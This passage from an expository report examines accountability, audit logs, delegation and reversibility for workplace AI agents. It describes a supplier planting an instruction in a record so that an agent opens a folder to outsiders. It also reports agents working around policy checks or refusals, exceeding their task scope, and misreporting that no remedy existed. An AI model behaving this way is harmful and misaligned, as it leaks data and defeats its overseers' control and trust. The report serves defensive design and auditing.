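The draft also lets a company choose whether to show a service the whole chain, part of it or only the latest actor. The address checker, for example, may not need the identity of the employee who started the clean-up. But a service can't base its decision on earlier actors it isn't shown. The proposal is still a work in progress, and it doesn't cover whether a request is safe or follows the company's rules, so an agent's request to open the folder could break those rules even with a perfect chain of signatures.

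### The confused deputy

Narrowing assumes that the authority an agent uses belongs to the person whose wishes it is carrying out. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case where this assumption was false. He calls it "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a protected directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

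The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for him. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular request. The code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose.

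Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. That worked for this case, but other programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for his own output file. Because the customer has no capability for the billing file, he couldn't get the compiler to write to it just by supplying its name.

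An office agent can become a confused deputy in at least two ways. In the first, a colleague without access to salary data asks an agent with access to retrieve it. If the agent uses its own account, the permission check passes because the *agent* may read salaries. A delegated token can prevent this if the salary system also checks whether the colleague, as the token's subject, may read them.

In the second case, a supplier plants a sentence in its own record asking for the folder to be opened. The supplier has no authority over the folder, but the agent does. A delegated token doesn't help much, because both names on it are genuine, the employee is allowed to share the folder, and the log line doesn't name the supplier, whose request the agent carried out.

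Capabilities would stop this attack if the employee had given the agent access only to the supplier records, because it couldn't open the folder. They would work less well if her task involved sharing some of the documents. The compiler's author could write one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, each with its own capability. A language model has no such separation, so the employee's instruction and the supplier's sentence can both lead it to use the same capability. Hardy's remedy limits what the agent can access when it follows a planted sentence, but can't make the model ignore the sentence.

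### Horton: keeping a name attached to delegated access

A capability, like a door key, works for whoever holds it, so a system built on capabilities seemed unable to record who did what. Systems that check each user against a list could log the user's name, but they gave every program the user ran all of that user's powers. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) gives the example of Solitaire, a card game that could do its player great harm if it misbehaved.

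Their protocol, Horton, attaches a responsible party to each piece of delegated access. Suppose that Alice can use Carol's wiki page and wants Bob to be able to use it too:

1. Alice's software asks Carol's software to create an access point for Bob.
2. Carol's software creates a new one, separate from Alice's, and labels it with Bob's identity. From then on, Carol can log whatever arrives through it as Bob's.
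3. Carol's software seals the new access so that only Bob's software can open it. Otherwise Alice could use it herself and let Bob take the blame.
4. Alice's software passes the sealed package to Bob's. Before Bob's software uses it, an exchange of sealed messages confirms that it came from Carol, so Alice can't slip Bob a fake and let Carol take the blame for bad service.
5. If Bob abuses the page, Carol closes his access point. Alice's keeps working.

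Alice can instead share her own access with Bob, but then Carol will hold Alice responsible for everything Bob does with it. This seems a sensible default for workplaces too. An employee who pastes her own token into an agent's settings would be responsible for the agent's requests as if she had made them. She could avoid this by having the database create separate access for the agent.

If the agent has its own identity, an administrator could cut it off at 14:04 without disturbing the employee, and the log would separate her edits from the agent's. Miller and colleagues use "blame" only for identifying the responsible party well enough to suspend its access, so blaming the agent in this sense wouldn't mean it was at fault. By their reasoning, the supplier database should treat the agent's conduct as separate from the employee's only if there is good reason to believe that the agent isn't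 just the employee under another name. An agent that acts on an employee's instructions is a borderline case, because it has a separate identity in the log but isn't independent of her.

### Linear: a human assignee and an agent delegate

The issue tracker Linear records both the person's name and the agent's on the work. Each agent has its own account, with its own token and a visible mark that it isn't a person. The agent's developer requests permissions, and whoever installs the agent decides which teams' data it can access.

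Linear at first let users assign an issue to an agent as they would to a colleague. In *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, Senthil Nathan recalls that some agents had dozens of issues and it wasn't obvious whom to talk to about them. Linear then separated assignment from delegation. An issue has a human assignee, who is accountable for the result, and may also have an agent as a delegate, which does the work. This follows the principle in Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* that "an agent cannot be held accountable".

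This fits Bovens's stricter definition of accountability. It also lets an outsider who dislikes what the agent is doing see at once whom to ask. How well that person can answer depends on how much work she has delegated.

An assignee who delegates 200 issues in an eight-hour day without breaks has 2 minutes and 24 seconds to read each issue, delegate it and check the result. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the checks alone would take more than 33 hours. If she instead checks 20 results picked at random, and the agent has got four of the 200 wrong, she has only about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four.

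She can still explain why she delegated this type of issue, what limits she set and how she picks results to check. For most of the 200, she can't explain why the agent acted as it did, and she may not know what it did. The design still identifies the owner of the task, but her answers now concern how she runs the whole operation. She can deserve blame if she delegated carelessly, though much of the blame belongs to her employer if it set the quota of 200.

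Human managers don't check everything either. A manager whose ten staff each handle 20 issues a day is responsible for 200 issues, and people generally accept this. But when someone asks about one of those issues, she can send them to the employee who handled it, who can give reasons and has something to lose. On Linear's own principle, an agent can't fill that role, so the assignee alone has to answer the questions that the manager and her ten staff would share.

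According to Linear's *Assign and delegate issues*, a company can write rules that automatically set an assignee and delegate each issue to an agent as soon as it comes in. A person can then be the accountable assignee for work she neither chose nor delegated, so questions about it should go first to whoever wrote the rule. A manager could use Linear's reports on how many issues each person and agent has to cap workloads, so that being the assignee doesn't become a formality.

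### Who owns an agent that a team shares?

Linear's makers decided who owns what, whereas *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) describes a study in which people sharing an editor worked this out themselves. Thirty people in 14 teams, mostly university staff and students, used the editor for a week on their own writing projects or a set essay. Anyone could create an agent by filling in a profile of its role and skills, and anyone could edit or use anyone else's agent. The agents suggested text in comments, and a person had to accept a suggestion before it entered the document.

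The teams created 39 agents and treated each agent's profile as belonging to its creator. Creators made ten of the 11 recorded changes to existing agents. One participant said of a teammate, "I considered his agents to be him." But the teams treated the agents' output as shared. Someone other than the commenter accepted 48 (35%) of the 136 accepted suggestions that agents made in reply to comments. People also preferred to start the agents themselves, and only 7 of the 67 tasks they set up had an automatic trigger.

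A single paragraph can therefore involve three people: one who wrote the agent's profile, one who asked for the text and one who accepted it. The person who accepted the text is the most answerable for putting it in the document, because she read it and could have rejected it. If the text contains a false claim that the profile encouraged, the person who wrote the profile should also have to explain it.

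The study was small, its participants mostly knew each other, and the worst outcome was a bad paragraph. Sharing agents this freely in an office would also raise Hardy's problem. If a finance manager creates an agent that runs on her own credential, a colleague who calls on it in a comment can use her access. The company could instead use a delegated token with the colleague as its subject each time he uses the agent, whoever wrote the agent's profile.

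### How practitioners respond to permission requests

When nobody can tell in advance what an agent will need, a company can let it ask at an approval gate. The log then contains the name of whoever allowed the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners handle these requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

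| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Less likely to let an agent delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Read requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim requests | 34% |
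| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

Respondents could choose more than one answer. Their criteria are good, and a security specialist might well suggest the same, but they are hard to apply to the fortieth request of the day. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Others stopped reading because the requests looked alike, or because they had three hours to deliver something.

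These are volunteers' self-reports, and probably flattering. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

The interviews also show the limits of gates. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed others. It had permission to make those edits, but he hadn't asked for them. Another person refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether this respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For instance, refusing to let an agent read a password file doesn't rule out other ways of getting a password.

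### When an approval makes someone answerable

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite as a sign of approval fatigue. Careful reviewers could also have that approval rate. Suppose that 70 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 70 and approve 93%. A reviewer who refused 7% at random would have the same approval rate but let through about 65 of the 70 harmful requests. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know how often they approve requests they should refuse.

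An experiment by Yan comes closer to measuring this. Salerno and colleagues report that 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Yan compared asking people about each action, having a model review each action, and letting people write their own rules in advance. People's own rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. Participants had mostly chosen "ask" when setting their rules, so they had to decide later, when they were busiest.

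A click on "approve" is weak evidence of a decision. Whether an employee is answerable for the action, and whether she is to blame for it, depends on what the window showed her, how long she had and whether she could refuse. Anscombe's point that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another also applies to approval. If the window reads "Update settings for 1 item?", the employee who clicks has approved a change of settings but not letting outsiders read the supplier contracts, even though both describe the same action. To get her approval for that, the software has to show in the window that outsiders will be able to read the contracts.

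The employee can still be asked why she approved a request by reflex, just as someone who signs a contract without reading it can be asked why she signed. She might answer that she doesn't like reading warnings, which reflects badly on her. But if she answers that 56 requests arrived in four minutes and her manager complains about delays, the manager also has to account for the approval.

A company can test whether approvers are actually reviewing requests by occasionally inserting a harmless fake that a careful person would refuse, and counting how often people refuse it. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If an approver refuses nine out of ten fakes, her approval in the log is evidence that she reviewed the request. If she approves nearly all of them, her approval is only a formality, and the company would do better to change the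 approval process than to discipline her.

The most obvious change is for the agent to ask less often. Salerno and colleagues suggest extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be approving only out of fatigue. For the supplier list, the agent could ask once each about the merges, the deletions, the folder and the emails, so the employee would make four decisions instead of 56. Grouping makes one bad merge easy to miss in a list of 40, so the software should put the doubtful ones at the top.

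## Audit: records that let someone else reach a verdict

If the employee allows the folder change at an approval gate, someone else may later have to check that she did and that she had the authority to do so. An auditor who examines the clean-up a month later shouldn't have to take anyone's word for what happened, least of all the agent's, since agents describe their own actions unreliably.

The company's log lists 56 actions with times, outcomes and an account name. It shows that something used this account to merge, delete, share and send, but not whether anyone broke a rule. The permission check tests whether an account *can* share a folder, while the company's rule may be about who has to agree first, so an action that follows the rule and one that breaks it can leave identical entries.

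In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They call that result accountability, but unlike Bovens's definition, theirs includes no forum or consequences. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) use Bovens's definition in *When Agents Act Unwatched*.

### The five parts of a verdict

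Nian and colleagues write an auditor's verdict as a list of five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each item depends on a different property of the record, which they call a dimension of auditability:

| Item | Dimension | What the auditor needs in the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | The agent changed the supplier folder to "anyone with the link" at 14:03 |
| *c*, its context | Lifecycle coverage | Anything the agent tried before that, and whether a gate stopped it |
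| *ν*, comply or violate | Policy checkability | The facts that the company's sharing rule refers to |
| *r*, the responsible chain | Responsibility attribution | The employee, the agent, any helper agent and any approver |
| *σ*, the integrity of the record | Evidence integrity | A reason to believe that nobody has edited the entries |

A record can do well on four of these and fail on the fifth. Action recoverability, for example, has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary details that the log keeps for each action. If the log lists all 56 actions, coverage is 100%. But if an auditor needs five details to reconstruct an action (time, account, operation, target and new value) and the log keeps only the time and the operation, fidelity is 40%. The auditor then knows that something deleted 12 records, but not which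 ones.

An action can look innocent without its context. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, nobody can tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the check. The number of missing steps also matters, because a log that covers nine out of ten phases of a run might lack one step or a thousand.

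The main measure of policy checkability is the share of a company's rules for which the record shows whether they were followed. For attribution, it is the share of actions that an auditor can trace back to the person who started them. A token that names both the agent and the employee helps the auditor do this, but the trail can still be lost when a helper agent further down the chain acts. Even a complete trail shows only who took part and doesn't establish who was at fault.

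A company would set a minimum for each dimension, and a run would count as auditable only if it met them all. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the minimums, so a vendor's claim that its agent is "auditable" means little unless the vendor states the minimums it used. They suggest that vendors and researchers publish a short "Auditability Card" covering the five dimensions and what happens when logs are missing.

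### Hash chains and signatures

Evidence integrity supports the rest, since the other four items are worthless if an administrator can quietly rewrite them. Nian and colleagues grade it in four levels:

- **Level 0, none:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only:** the system doesn't let anyone delete or reorder entries, but no mathematical link binds them together.
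- **Level 2, hash-chained:** a change to one entry breaks the links that follow it.
- **Level 3, signed:** an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the software hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

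```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
```

Suppose entry 2 records the folder change, and an administrator edits "anyone with the link" to "people in the company". The stored h2 no longer matches the entry. If the administrator replaces h2, then h3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

However, an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards, and the result will be consistent. The chain reveals the tampering only if somebody else has kept a copy of a later hash. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a consistent chain.

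Only the holder of a private key can create a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The administrator therefore can't change a signed record without detection unless he has the private key. For this reason, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a recording service that is independent of the agent, the user and the tools. For important actions, the service would also register the record with a transparency log, an append-only list that issues receipts, so that nobody can later deny that the record existed.

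Signing a log doesn't make its entries true. If the software recorded an agent's action under the employee's name, the signed log will preserve that error. Signing an old log doesn't help much either, because the signature can only reveal changes made after it was added.

### A rule that the log can't decide

Suppose the company requires the folder owner's approval before anyone shares a folder outside the company. The head of purchasing owns the folder. The employee's account can share it, and the agent used that account to share it at 14:03.

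To apply the rule, the auditor needs the new sharing setting, the time of the change, the folder's owner, and an approval field that contains who approved what, and when. The verdict then depends on the approval:

| What the log contains about approval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Head of purchasing approved outside access to this folder at 13:40 | Comply |
| Head of purchasing approved it at 14:20 | Violate, because the approval came afterwards |
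| Employee approved it at 14:02 | Violate, because she doesn't own the folder |
| Approval: none | Violate |
| No approval field | Undecidable |

The entry for the folder change is the same in every row. Without the approval field, it fits all four histories above, only one of which complies with the rule.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and *R* the set of fields that the relevant log entries contain between them. The record can decide the rule only if

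F ⊆ R

If a required field appears in none of those entries, the condition fails and the result is ⊥, meaning undecidable. Adding more entries without that field doesn't help, so a log of a million sharing events with no approval field can't show that any of them complied.

They admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of deciding a rule. The result matters because someone, often a developer who has never seen the rule, chooses the fields long before an incident, and nobody can recover an omitted field from the log later. A strict reading goes slightly too far, because it would make the rule undecidable even for a folder that the agent shared only with colleagues, where any auditor could see that the rule doesn't apply. "Undecidable" here means undecidable from the record alone. The auditor could still ask the head of purchasing whether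 she had agreed, but after a leak she has an interest in the answer.

A field can also be present but ambiguous. Google's Workspace Studio lets people build automated "flows" across its mail, documents and other services. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* describes a "User approved" field that is "True" if a user approved an agent's action and blank otherwise. A blank might mean that nobody approved the action or that the software didn't record the approval. Recording "False" when nobody approved would remove the doubt. Even "True" wouldn't settle the sharing rule, because the field doesn't show who approved the action or when.

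### What such a record costs

Collecting all this while an agent works takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program from their own group that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text in the request, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry in every case.

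Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It would have added about half a second to the 56 actions of the supplier clean-up. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would cause about 12 false alarms a day, enough to annoy the person who has to clear them.

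Aegis is weakest on the responsible chain. It records which program made the call and in which session, but not the full series of hand-overs that led to the call. If the clean-up agent had asked a helper to open the folder, the log might identify only the helper. The group also hasn't yet demonstrated an audit that covers all five dimensions on a single live system.

Nian and colleagues also argue that today's agents are far from auditable, relying on a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 findings. Those findings are about security, and almost two-thirds concern tools that accept input from a model without checking it. A tool with that flaw may well produce poor records, but the scan didn't examine the records. The total may also overstate the number of security flaws. When the group scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the same program, automatic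 sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers.

If the logs are missing, the agents' text may still contain evidence of which agent wrote it. The group's tracing method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the right key can detect the pattern, but can't use it to recover an approval that nobody wrote down. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. With all identifying labels removed, the figure fell to 22–24%, against 0–4% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so 22–24% is unimpressive unless the score measures something harder than picking the right agent.

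### Activity logs and version histories

In ordinary workplace software, the evidence for a verdict is usually spread over at least two places, the agent's activity log and the version history of the data it changed. They answer different questions:

| Question | Agent's activity log | Version history |
|---|---|---|
| Which run made this change? | Often | Rarely |
| What did the record contain before? | Rarely | Yes |
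| What had the agent read by then? | Often, as a list of files | No |
| What did those files contain at the time? | Rarely | Yes |
| Who opened the folder to outsiders? | Yes, if it covers sharing | No, because no document changed |

Suppose the auditor suspects that a supplier planted an instruction in its own record. The activity log shows that the agent read record 31 at 14:01, but when the auditor opens the record, nothing looks odd because the supplier removed the instruction at 14:10. The auditor needs the activity log to find out when the agent read the record, and the version history to see what the record said at that time.

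Large vendors record much of what an auditor would need for this. Google logs a separate event for each Drive file that its AI assistant, Gemini, reads for a user (Google, 2024), and has added a similar event for mail, marked with the name of the application (Google, 2025). Microsoft logs who used its assistant, Copilot, when and where, with references to the files and sites Copilot drew on. According to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), Microsoft's log now also records when administrators publish, update or remove agents, so an auditor can check whether someone altered the agent between the incident and the inquiry.

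It can be hard to match an edit to the agent run that made it. When a Workspace Studio flow edits a document, Google logs the edit in that document's service with the flow's owner as the actor. The Studio log records the run separately, under its own ID. Google says that logs from a flow's execution do show that the flow acted and under whose authority. But if the purchasing employee corrected an address on her phone at 14:02 while an agent was merging the same supplier, an auditor with only a name and a time couldn't tell her edit from the agent's unless each version also stored a run ID.

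Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* leaves a similar uncertainty. It lists the user as the actor for actions "initiated or assisted by Gemini", which covers both a person who accepted a suggested sentence and a person who did nothing. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (August 2026) announced separate identities for agents, which ought to make the two cases easier to distinguish.

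Atlassian's issue tracker, Jira, divides the evidence in much the same way. Each issue's history shows which fields changed, with their old and new values, while automation rules have a separate log of their runs. A rule makes its changes under an account that the company chooses, which may not belong to the person whose edit triggered the rule, so an auditor who reads only the issue's history could easily question the wrong person.

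The instruction given to the agent can be the hardest record to find. Microsoft says its audit log captures prompts and responses, but it also describes entries that identify a conversation and its messages by ID, and a separate security tool that "attempts to retrieve the chat text". A company would do well to test whether it can retrieve an instruction before it needs one. A search can also miss events after an administrator renames a user in Google's system, because searching for the old name no longer finds that user's events.

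Google handles one of these joins well. Its log for "skills", reusable sets of instructions for Gemini, includes version IDs for the skill and the source document, so an auditor can find the exact wording in force when someone ran the skill.

### Authorship marks in code

Programmers have long kept both kinds of evidence together. Most of them track changes to code with Git, which stores each change as a commit. A commit contains the state of the files, an author's name, a time, a message and the hash of the previous commit, so the commits form a hash chain. Programmers can also sign their commits. The command `git blame` shows who last changed each line of a file, but that person may not be at fault for a problem in the line, since they may only have adjusted the spacing.

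Git takes the author's name from the settings on the computer that made the commit and doesn't check it. A coding agent on an employee's laptop will normally commit under her name unless its maker has arranged otherwise. Git protects the recorded name from later changes whether or not it was right, so an intact history doesn't reliably show who made a commit.

Toolmakers have added labels to commits to deal with this, but they differ on whether to list the human or the agent as the author. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to the commit message that lists Claude as a co-author, which the user can switch off. GitHub's Copilot coding agent commits under its own name and lists the person who assigned the task as the co-author. Counting commits by author would therefore attribute much the same work to the human in the first case and the agent in the second.

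In its guidance on AI coding assistants, the Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model. It forbids agents from adding "Signed-off-by", the line with which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Whoever adds that line takes responsibility for the contribution, however much of it an agent wrote.

These marks don't show which lines the agent wrote, what the person asked for or whether she read the result. A missing mark isn't evidence of human authorship either, since anyone can delete the mark before committing.

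### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period.

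These duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that tidies a supplier list would not normally be one, but an agent in an issue tracker could be, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance. A company that lets an agent assign tickets based on who closed previous ones fastest should probably assume that the agent is high-risk under the Act.

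An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those at work, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 12 also requires less than the five dimensions. It requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the people who verified each match. It doesn't require an approval field for other systems, so a company could probably comply with Article 12 and still have a log with too little information to decide whether the sharing rule was followed.

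Companies can also miss the six-month minimum without realising it. Topedia reports that Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence. Six months is always at least 181 days, so a deployer on the cheaper plan would have to export its logs to comply.

Other laws may apply regardless of how the AI Act classifies an agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and the EU's payment services directive, which require companies to be able to attribute and audit transactions. They warn that a log entry such as "payment executed" doesn't connect the payment to anyone's approval. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices may be much more likely to fall under these rules than one that cleans up suppliers' addresses.

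### The missing standard

Joining logs is even harder when an agent's work crosses company boundaries. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to know which of the three agents went wrong, but each company has only its own part of the record.

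They propose four types of record that share a common trace ID:

- **Interaction records** contain what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- **Action records** contain what happened at the tool or service, as the service observed it and not as the agent reported it.
- **Delegation records** contain who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** contain each change in what the agent was allowed to do.

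With these records, the traveller could see whether her own agent, the agency or the airline dropped "cheap" from the request. The design can't help if a service refuses to record what it did or if all the parties collude.

Kühlewind has tried to turn this into a standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May 2026 for a meeting that could lead to a working group. The request had backers from Ericsson, Microsoft and elsewhere. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and its public record of the decision gives no reason. In a May message on the IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, a participant had pointed to "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, but nothing shows that this was the reason. The IETF did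 take up other work on agents, and three of the five exploratory meetings it held in July concerned how AI agents communicate and coordinate.

Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September. It has no formal standing and will expire in March 2027 unless they renew it. Another draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026), notes that no standard yet defines a portable, unchangeable record of which agent used whose credential, for what and when. In the meantime, a company that needs such a record from its suppliers can ask for one in its contracts, starting with a shared trace ID.

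### Logs as surveillance

A log good enough to audit the agent also records what the employee asked for, in her own words, when she asked, and how quickly she approved things. If the company keeps prompts, a manager could search them for complaints about managers. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping for accountability raised fears of surveillance and met resistance. Employees who expect their manager to read their prompts may move the work to a private account that the company doesn't log, which would leave the auditor worse off.

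Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that a trace ID, which lets an auditor follow one task across several services, also lets others follow a person. They suggest using separate identifiers for each service, encrypting records so that only certain auditors can read them, and registering only a hash of a conversation while the text stays under the company's control. A plain hash protects short instructions poorly, because anyone who guesses "clean up the supplier list" can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it prevents this.

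A company can avoid much of the conflict by using its rules to decide what to record. To check whether a run followed the sharing rule, the auditor needs the folder, its owner, the new setting, the approval and two timestamps, none of which contain anything the employee typed. The company could keep those fields for every run and store the prompts for a shorter period, locked so that they can be opened only after an incident and by two people together.

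The prompts can't be deleted entirely, though, because an investigator needs them to find out whether the agent followed the employee's instruction or a planted one. Deleting them would hurt the employee most if she were innocent. Nian and colleagues concede that their work doesn't establish which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Telling them what the logs contain and who can open them would be sensible for any agent, high-risk or not.

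### Who reads the logs?

Sceptics also doubt that anybody will read the whole log, and they are right that nobody will read every entry. If 500 employees each start one run like the supplier clean-up every day, the log grows by 28,000 entries a day. At ten seconds per entry, reading one day's entries would take almost 78 hours. Google's standard export, which stops at 100,000 rows, would hold less than four days of entries.

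Programs can do most of the reading. A check for the sharing rule could run on every entry and show a person only the violations and the undecidable cases. It could raise the alarm at 14:03, whereas a person might learn of the leak only when a supplier complained, perhaps after the log had expired. This works for rules that refer to fields. A rule such as "don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" requires judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. A log that nobody reads day to day can still be valuable after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

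A stronger complaint is that a log can become a substitute for action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, for safeguards that a reader could clearly see. They found records of the agent's actions in 37 documents, the placement of checkpoints in six, ways to recover from a wrong action in two, and ways for people to challenge such an action in one. They chose documents rich in technical detail and could not see what companies do in private, so the counts don't measure how common these safeguards are. The counts do suggest that designers describe how to monitor an agent far more readily than how to answer for its actions. Shi and DiFranzo worry that a full log then shifts the work of finding and proving an error onto users, when it is too late to stop it.

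The suppliers are in an even weaker position, because they can't open the company's log. A supplier whose contract leaked doesn't need the whole trace, and shouldn't be given it, because it contains other suppliers' details. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that someone in that position may need to know only which action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. If the company's notice includes the ID of the 14:03 log entry, the supplier can dispute that action and the auditor will know which one the supplier means.

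## Reversibility: what it means to be able to undo an action

A supplier who disputes the 14:03 log entry will probably ask the company to undo the change. The company can close the folder in seconds, but a rival firm that has already read the contracts will still know what they say, and that may be what the supplier cares about. The meaning of "undo" also matters before anything goes wrong, because some systems let agents act without approval whenever someone could undo the result.

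### A definition from automated planning

Automated planning, a branch of computer science, studies how to find sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Reversibility matters in planning because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end, a state from which no sequence reaches the goal. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if other actions can restore the state that existed before it.

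In STRIPS, the simple formal language they use, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Taking an action *a* in a state *s* removes some facts and adds others:

a[s] = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

A sequence of actions π reverses *a* if it can run in the new state and leads back to the old one:

π[a[s]] = s

Suppose *s* contains the fact "only the purchasing team can open the folder". The agent's action deletes this fact and adds "anyone with the link can open the folder". Restricting access to the purchasing team again reverses the action.

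Faber and colleagues focus on a stricter property, uniform reversibility, which requires one fixed sequence of actions to undo the original action in every state from a chosen set. For example, an agent might open many folders to outsiders when some had been open to the purchasing team and others to the whole company. All the folders now have the same setting, so no fixed sequence can restore both kinds, though someone with a record of the old settings could still restore each folder. If every folder had been open to the purchasing team, one sequence would restore them all without a record.

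Checking for uniform reversibility can be slow even in this language. Deciding whether a reasonably short sequence works in all states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Workplace software is even harder to check, because nobody has written down all its facts and actions.

### By whom, how fast, at what cost?

Whether a reverse sequence exists depends on which actions a person has available. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company could restore the data from its off-site backups but PocketOS couldn't, so reversibility isn't a property of the action alone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and what a rollback costs in practice, not on who authorises it. The paper is right about authorisation, since a manager's signature doesn't make a shredded contract readable, but reversibility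 also depends on who is trying to undo the action. That person also has to know that a remedy exists, and Replit's agent told its user that there wasn't one.

The planning definition sets no limit on the number of steps or the time needed to undo an action. By this definition, an action that takes two million steps or a month to reverse is as reversible as one that takes two steps or a second.

It also applies only to effects that someone has chosen to include in the state. If the state includes only the contents of mailboxes, recalling a message that someone has already read counts as a perfect reversal. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) leaves out the time and tokens (units of text that models process) that an agent has used, because no rollback can recover them. That makes sense for an algorithm that has to choose where to roll back to, but PocketOS's founder, who spent a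 Saturday rebuilding bookings, would probably count the time he lost.

A more useful definition therefore specifies who has to undo the action. An action is reversible for an actor if that actor can remove its effects with the means and time available. Anyone who calls an action reversible in this sense should be able to say which effects they mean.

### Reversal, compensation and forgiveness

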